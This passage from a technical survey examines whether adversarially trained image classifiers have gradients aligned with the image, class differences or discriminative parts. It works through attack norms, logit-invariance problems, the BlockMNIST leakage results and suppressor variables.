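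Their most striking result comes from bird photographs with records of where people looked. They measured the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and in the gaze map. Ordinary Euclidean attacks hardly changed this overlap, which was 33.4% without attacks and 31.8% at the largest budget. When they weighted the perturbations using each training image's gaze map, the overlap reached 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%.

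The shape of an attack can therefore influence the gradient, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the norm. The gaze maps supplied new information about each image. Gong and his coauthors also reversed the perturbation at the pixels people looked at most so that it lowered the loss, which rewards large gradients there in a way that no norm constraint does.

Lunk and colleagues come closest to testing this directly. In a two-dimensional example, they made both labels equally likely throughout a central square, so the data didn't determine where the boundary should go there. After ℓ∞ training, parts of the boundary ran parallel to the axes, so the gradient at those parts pointed along a single coordinate. After Euclidean training, the boundary was roughly diagonal.

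They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured the gradient's Hoyer sparsity, another score from 0 to 1 that doesn't depend on the gradient's length. Sparsity rose with the attack budget in ℓ∞ training, but barely changed in Euclidean training and even fell at larger budgets. The Euclidean attacks were strong enough to affect both accuracy and gradient size, so weak attacks alone don't explain the difference. Weight decay had little effect on sparsity.

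The dual-norm account predicts this contrast, which is hard to attribute to the data or the architecture. The contrast doesn't show that ℓ∞ training produces maps with only a few active pixels. On ImageNet, most gradient values in a robust network were close to zero, but very few were exactly zero. In two-layer networks that distinguished frogs from ships, adversarial training raised Hoyer sparsity from 0.12 to 0.20. Gaussian noise scores about 0.21 if each color value counts separately, so a map can score higher without looking sparse.

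The two norms also gave different results in the pixel-removal tests by Kim and his coauthors. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) reports that Euclidean training was better at emphasizing important features, while ℓ∞ training was better at identifying unimportant ones.

### A cleaner test

A better experiment would be to train the same architecture on the same images against ℓ∞, Euclidean and ℓ1 attacks, from several random initializations for each. Gradients of the logit difference should be sparsest after ℓ∞ training and most evenly spread after ℓ1 training. Maps from different norms should also differ more than maps from different initializations under the same norm.

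The optimizer has to stay the same too, because it can favor a norm by itself. Ordinary gradient descent leads linear classifiers on separable data to the largest Euclidean margin. Faghri and colleagues show that using only the signs of the gradient leads to the largest ℓ1 margin instead.

Choosing comparable budgets is the hard part. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest multiplying the ℓ∞ budget by the square root of the number of pixel values to get the Euclidean budget, and by the number itself to get the ℓ1 budget. For CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 then corresponds to an ℓ1 budget of about 96 and a Euclidean budget of about 1.74, which is over three times the 0.5 used in many experiments.

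Matching the networks by robustness is no easier, because measured robustness depends on the attack used to test it. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that a sparse attack had to change 1.27% of the pixels to fool a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, and only 2.44% with it. It would be simpler to train each kind of network at many attack budgets and compare networks that have equal accuracy on clean images.

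One more training condition would separate the effect of the norm from sparsity already in the data. Faghri and colleagues have built an attack that limits how much each spatial frequency can change, instead of each pixel. Training against it should favor gradients with few frequencies, and a pattern made of few frequencies usually covers many pixels. If the maps were still as sparse in pixels as after ordinary ℓ∞ training, the attack norm would be an unlikely cause of that sparsity.

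## Is the gradient aligned with the image, the class difference or the discriminative parts?

The attack norm can make a gradient sparser or more even, but this doesn't settle what a robust network's gradient resembles. Researchers have proposed that it resembles the image itself, a difference between the classes, or the parts of the image that identify its class. Photographs rarely let us tell these proposals apart. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), which studies attacks that reconstruct faces from a face classifier, reports that the gradients of adversarially trained networks trace the eyes, nose, mouth and contours of a face. These features are in the image, differ between people and help identify the person, so the gradients are consistent with all three proposals. More informative tests change the coding of the pixels, the logits or the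 background.

### Moving the zero point

The alignment α is based on an inner product with the image, so it depends on which image is chosen as the origin. For the image (3, 4) and a linear classifier with weights (1, 1) and a bias of −5, the output is 2, the margin is 1.41 and α is 4.95, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.99. If we subtract 3.5 from both pixels of every image and raise the bias to 2, the image becomes (−0.5, 0.5) and α drops to zero, but the output, margin and gradient stay the same.

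Subtracting other vectors can give α any value at this image. In a deep network, changing the first layer's biases compensates for the shift in the same way, except at the edges of the image, because of padding.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) demonstrates the problem using two equivalent MNIST networks, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their gradients were identical, but the maps made by multiplying each pixel by its gradient were not. α is the absolute value of such a map's sum, divided by the gradient's length, so it can also change with the pixel coding. When values run from 0 to 1, the black background is zero and only the digit's strokes contribute to the sum, whereas from −1 to 0, white is zero and only the background contributes.

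Etmann and colleagues acknowledge that α depends on shifts, normalization and color space, and that the gradient at black pixels still affects α because it contributes to the gradient's length. For the image (1, 0), whose second pixel is black, the gradient (1, 0) gives an alignment of 1 and the gradient (1, −1) only 0.71. The second gradient may be more informative, because black pixels can matter to the class, as when missing strokes distinguish a 3 from an 8.

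They also remark that α equals the absolute value of the correlation between the image and the gradient if both have a mean of zero and the image has length 1. This suggests using the correlation as a remedy. It would remove the effect of adding a constant to every pixel, but not that of subtracting, say, the average training image.

A defender of the margin account could reply that the zero point isn't arbitrary for a bias-free network, because its logits are all equal at the all-zero image. A simple test would be to train bias-free networks on both MNIST codings. If the maps looked equally good, the equality between margin and alignment probably wouldn't explain the visible resemblance, since it involves the strokes in one coding and the background in the other.

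### The same function in every logit

Even with a fixed zero point, the gradient of a single logit is a poor basis for comparison, because adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes that gradient but no prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret show that the loss gradient doesn't change either. For class i and the cross-entropy loss, it is

−∇Ψᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ ∇Ψⱼ,

where pⱼ is the probability of class j. The addition contributes −∇h to the first part and, because the probabilities sum to 1, ∇h to the second, so the two cancel.

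In the bias-free example from the margin account, the image was (3, 4) and the two logits had gradients (1, 2) and (2, 0). The first class was predicted, with an alignment α of 4.92. Adding 2x₁ + 2x₂ to both logits changes the first gradient to (3, 4), which equals the image and has an alignment of 5. Adding 3x₁ − 5x₂ instead changes it to (4, −3), which is perpendicular to the image and has an alignment of zero. In all three cases, the predicted class leads by 5 and the binarized alignment α†, which uses the gradient of the logit difference, is 2.24.

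*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes the same theoretical point, and *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) applies it to an altered version of VGG19, an ImageNet classifier. Heatmaps based on the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner regardless of class, while those based on its probabilities were unchanged. The heatmaps came from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels, but the same argument applies.

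Training can also change logit gradients without a matching change in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, Srinivas and Fleuret trained one network so that the density implied by its logits fit real images better, and another so that it fit them worse. The first reached 72.2% accuracy and the second 74.9%, compared with 78.0% for ordinary training. The second had the noisiest gradients of all, despite being more accurate than the first. Both methods act directly on the logits, so they can change the part that all classes share as well as the differences between classes.

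The binarized alignment doesn't have this problem, because it depends on the difference between two logits, which is log(pᵢ/pⱼ). Two networks that give the same probabilities for every input must therefore have the same α†. Identical predicted labels don't guarantee this, since the two networks' logit differences can be zero on the same boundary but have different slopes elsewhere.

Close probabilities don't guarantee close gradients either. Srinivas and Fleuret add a ripple ε sin(mx) to the loss, which changes its value by at most ε but its slope by up to εm. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the slope at a pixel can change by 10. Adversarial training would do little to remove this ripple, because the loss under attack also changes by at most 0.001. A gradient penalty would penalize it heavily.

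### Measuring alignment with the other class

Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020), in *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, proposed a target that avoids both problems. Let x′ be the point nearest to the image x among all possible images of the nearest rival class, and let Δx = x′ − x. Their measure is the average cosine between Δx and the gradient of the logit difference (rival class minus true class). Shifting all the images doesn't change Δx, and adding the same function to every logit doesn't change this gradient. The measure also keeps the cosine's sign, so a gradient that points away from the rival class lowers the average.

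Their first theorem connects this cosine to the margin. If a flat boundary separates two images, their distances to it add up to the length of the line between them, measured perpendicular to the boundary:

ρ(x) + ρ(x′) = ‖Δx‖ cos δ,

where δ is now the angle between Δx and the gradient. Suppose the images are (3, 4) and (4, 2), which makes Δx = (1, −2), with a length of 2.24. If the gradient points along (0, −1), the cosine is 0.89 and the two margins add up to 2. Changing the bias moves the boundary towards one image and away from the other, but as long as it stays between them, the total is the same. The bias term that complicates the relation between margin and α therefore drops out.

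The formula requires the network to compute the same linear function at both images, but the theorem assumes only that the network is linear around each one. Suppose images lie on a line and the network's output zigzags, crossing zero at 1, 2 and 3. Images at 0 and 4 belong to different classes and each has a margin of 1, so their margins total 2, but the formula gives 4.

The definition is geometric, but Δx is hard to find in practice. For real images, Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues trained a generator to change an image of one class into one of the other. A second network judged whether the result belonged to the new class, and a penalty kept the changes small. On two artificial datasets where the correct directions were known, the generated directions had average cosines of 0.87 and 0.89 with them.

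One of these datasets consists of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Here the theory predicts that the average margin is 0.15 times the alignment, and the measured ratio was between 0.148 and 0.151. But the nearest point of the other class lies along the same radius as the image, so this dataset can't show which target is better.

The table gives their results on three sets of images: large and small squares, handwritten 3s and 5s, and chest x-rays labeled for a lung disease. Each task has two classes, so the gradients of the loss and the logit difference lie along the same line. The last column shows the Euclidean attack budget at which half of the test images are misclassified.

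| Images | Training | Cosine with Δx | Absolute cosine with the image | Attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Ordinary | 0.026 | 0.022 | 16.5 |
| Squares | Adversarial | 0.222 | 0.151 | 61.3 |
| Squares | Reward for alignment with Δx | 0.926 | 0.357 | 61.9 |
| Digits | Ordinary | 0.171 | 0.013 | 2.23 |
| Digits | Adversarial | 0.345 | 0.040 | 4.20 |
| Digits | Reward for alignment with Δx | 0.678 | 0.196 | 3.88 |
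| X-rays | Ordinary | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.73 |
| X-rays | Adversarial | 0.081 | 0.023 | 4.97 |
| X-rays | Reward for alignment with Δx | 0.163 | 0.064 | 2.91 |

The gradients of adversarially trained networks aligned better with Δx than with the image in every case, even though ignoring the cosine's sign favors the image. For the digits, their cosine with the image was barely above the average of about 0.03 for a random direction in 784 dimensions. However, the cosine with the image depends on how the pixels are coded. Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues scaled pixel values to between −1 and 1, so the black background weighed heavily in it. The cosine with Δx doesn't depend on this choice.

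Higher alignment did not always come with more robustness. On digits and x-rays, the reward produced about twice as much alignment as adversarial training, but less robustness. One suggested explanation is that adversarial training also helps in other ways, for example by making the network more linear around each image. The x-ray results are the least informative, because those classifiers were only 64% to 66% accurate.

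The comparison also leaves out the difference between the class averages. For the squares, Δx is the same for every image apart from its sign, so it is a global class difference. For the digits, the average 5 minus the average 3 might have scored nearly as well as a direction specific to each image. Comparing each gradient with the Δx of a different digit from the same class would show how much it matters that Δx is specific to the image.

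### Images with an irrelevant half

BlockMNIST, the artificial dataset from *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, separates these targets better. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One is a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other is a fixed "null" pattern of a square with lines across it. Ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking the null block changed almost none of their predictions.

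Ordinary networks nevertheless showed the feature leakage described earlier. Their gradients highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit. When the researchers retrained ordinary networks with the digit always at the top, the null block disappeared from their maps too, so the null pattern wasn't the cause.

The difference between the class averages also leaks into the null block. The null pattern appears equally often at the top and bottom in both classes, so it cancels, but the difference between an average 0 and an average 1 remains in both halves. A linear classifier that used this difference as its weights would have a gradient with digit strokes in the null block of every image. An image's nearby counterpart in the other class would normally have its blocks in the same order, since swapping them changes both halves of the image. Subtracting one from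 the other then cancels the null block and leaves a difference only in the digit block.

| Target | Does it change when pixel values shift? | What should appear in the null block? | Do robust networks agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image | Yes | The null pattern | No |
| Difference between class averages | No | Digit strokes | No |
| Difference from a nearby counterpart | No | Nothing | Yes |
| Discriminative parts | No | Nothing | Yes |

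These results count against the global form of the class-difference account and favor the transport and manifold accounts. They don't refute the margin account, because the digit alone can supply the inner product that the margin requires. Normal alignment predicts that the gradient copies the null pattern, but only for training images, and the study measured leakage on test images, so the results don't test this prediction. The results are also consistent with the score accounts, because the null pattern is the same in both classes and so cancels in the log-odds, and because it is already at its most likely value, where a class score is close to zero.

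The same paper compared ordinary and robust networks on real images by keeping only the pixels with the largest or smallest gradients and training new networks on these reduced images. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class ImageNet, when fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, those with the largest gradients were less useful for classification than those with the smallest. For robust networks, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful. The test assumes that the new networks learn the same features as the original ones.

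The researchers also checked whether ordinary networks have poor saliency maps because of noise left over from random initialization. After training, gradient values were at least ten times larger than their starting values and uncorrelated with them, so the leftover noise that Melamed and her coauthors describe can't be the main cause in these networks.

### Why robust training could remove the leak

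A simplified version of BlockMNIST shows how the geometry could produce this result. Each image has ten pixels, and one of the first five is 1 or −1, depending on the class. All the others are zero. The paper proves that, for data of this kind, an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can reach the theoretical endpoint of ordinary training with equally large gradients at all the positions where the signal could appear. (This endpoint is called a max-margin classifier, but the margin in question is the smallest output for a given weight size, not a distance in input space.)

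If each of the five positions has a weight of 1, an image of the positive class has an output of 1. An ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 0.35, as in the paper's experiment, can lower each of the five values by 0.35. This reduces the output to 1 − 5 × 0.35 = −0.75 and flips the prediction.

A network can resist this attack by ignoring small values. Suppose it computes

ReLU(xⱼ − 0.35) − ReLU(−xⱼ − 0.35)

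for each of the five positions and adds the results. The output for the original image is 0.65, and the attack can only reduce it to 0.30, because changes at the empty positions have no effect. The gradient is now 1 at the occupied position and zero everywhere else. The adversarially trained network in the experiment had the same kind of map, while the ordinary one gave equal weight to all five positions.

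This explanation depends only on the positions of the images and the size of the attack. Biases weaken the connection between robustness and alignment in the margin account, but here they provide the thresholds that make the saliency map specific to each image.

### Later tests

Srinivas and colleagues built a similar dataset with the letter "A" randomly placed above or below an MNIST digit. They added noise to the letter or the digit and compared the effects on the output, rather than only looking at the maps. An ordinary ResNet-18 was already less sensitive to noise on the letter, and the difference was much larger for an adversarially trained one. This supports their hypothesis that robust networks ignore the parts of an image that don't indicate its class. But the letter never varies, so noise on it also takes the image off the data manifold. The experiment therefore can't distinguish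 between robust networks ignoring irrelevant content and ignoring only changes that never occur in the data.

In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) used integrated gradients to measure the leakage on BlockMNIST. The map's size in the null block was 3.66 for ordinary training, 3.46 with a gradient penalty, 3.32 with single-step adversarial training and 2.31 with PGD training. The gradient penalty raised accuracy under a Euclidean attack from 73.6% to 83.5% but hardly reduced the leakage, and they conclude that adversarial robustness isn't enough to suppress it.

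Their own method, which penalizes the gradient of log Σⱼ exp(Ψⱼ), gave the lowest leakage, 2.26. But adding the same function to every logit changes both this gradient and their leakage measure, so some of the improvement may come from a part of the logits that doesn't affect predictions. The measure also isn't scaled by the size of the map in the digit block, so smaller logits would lower it too.

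Yang and colleagues also tested the gradient penalty on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. The penalty lowered accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 62.9% to 58.2%. When the background helps predict the label, a robustly trained model's saliency map may well still highlight it.

### Where the remaining targets disagree

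The nearby-counterpart and discriminative-parts accounts make the same prediction when the background is fixed, but not when it varies together with the object, like the pixel that showed the lighting in an earlier example. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) gives a simpler version. The first pixel is z + η, where z is the class signal, 1 or −1, and η is noise. The second pixel is η alone. It carries no information about the class by itself, but subtracting it from the first pixel, with weights (1, −1), recovers z exactly.

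*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) criticizes gradient maps for assigning importance to such variables. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the map is for, because the classifier uses the second pixel even though that pixel doesn't distinguish the classes.

The two targets now differ. Under Srinivas and colleagues' definition, only the first pixel is discriminative, so a perceptually aligned gradient should be zero at the second pixel. But if η can take any value, the nearest point of the other class lies in the direction (−1, 1), which involves both pixels equally. The difference between the class averages involves only the first pixel.

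A robust classifier should follow the nearest counterpart, at least against weak attacks. With the weights (1, −1), every image has a margin of 0.71, so no smaller Euclidean perturbation can cause an error. A classifier that used only the first pixel would misclassify every positive image with η below −1. An image version could add random lighting to both a digit and a separate patch. The patch should appear in the saliency maps of robust networks with the opposite sign to the lighting on the digit if the networks follow the nearest counterpart, and should stay blank if they highlight only discriminative parts.
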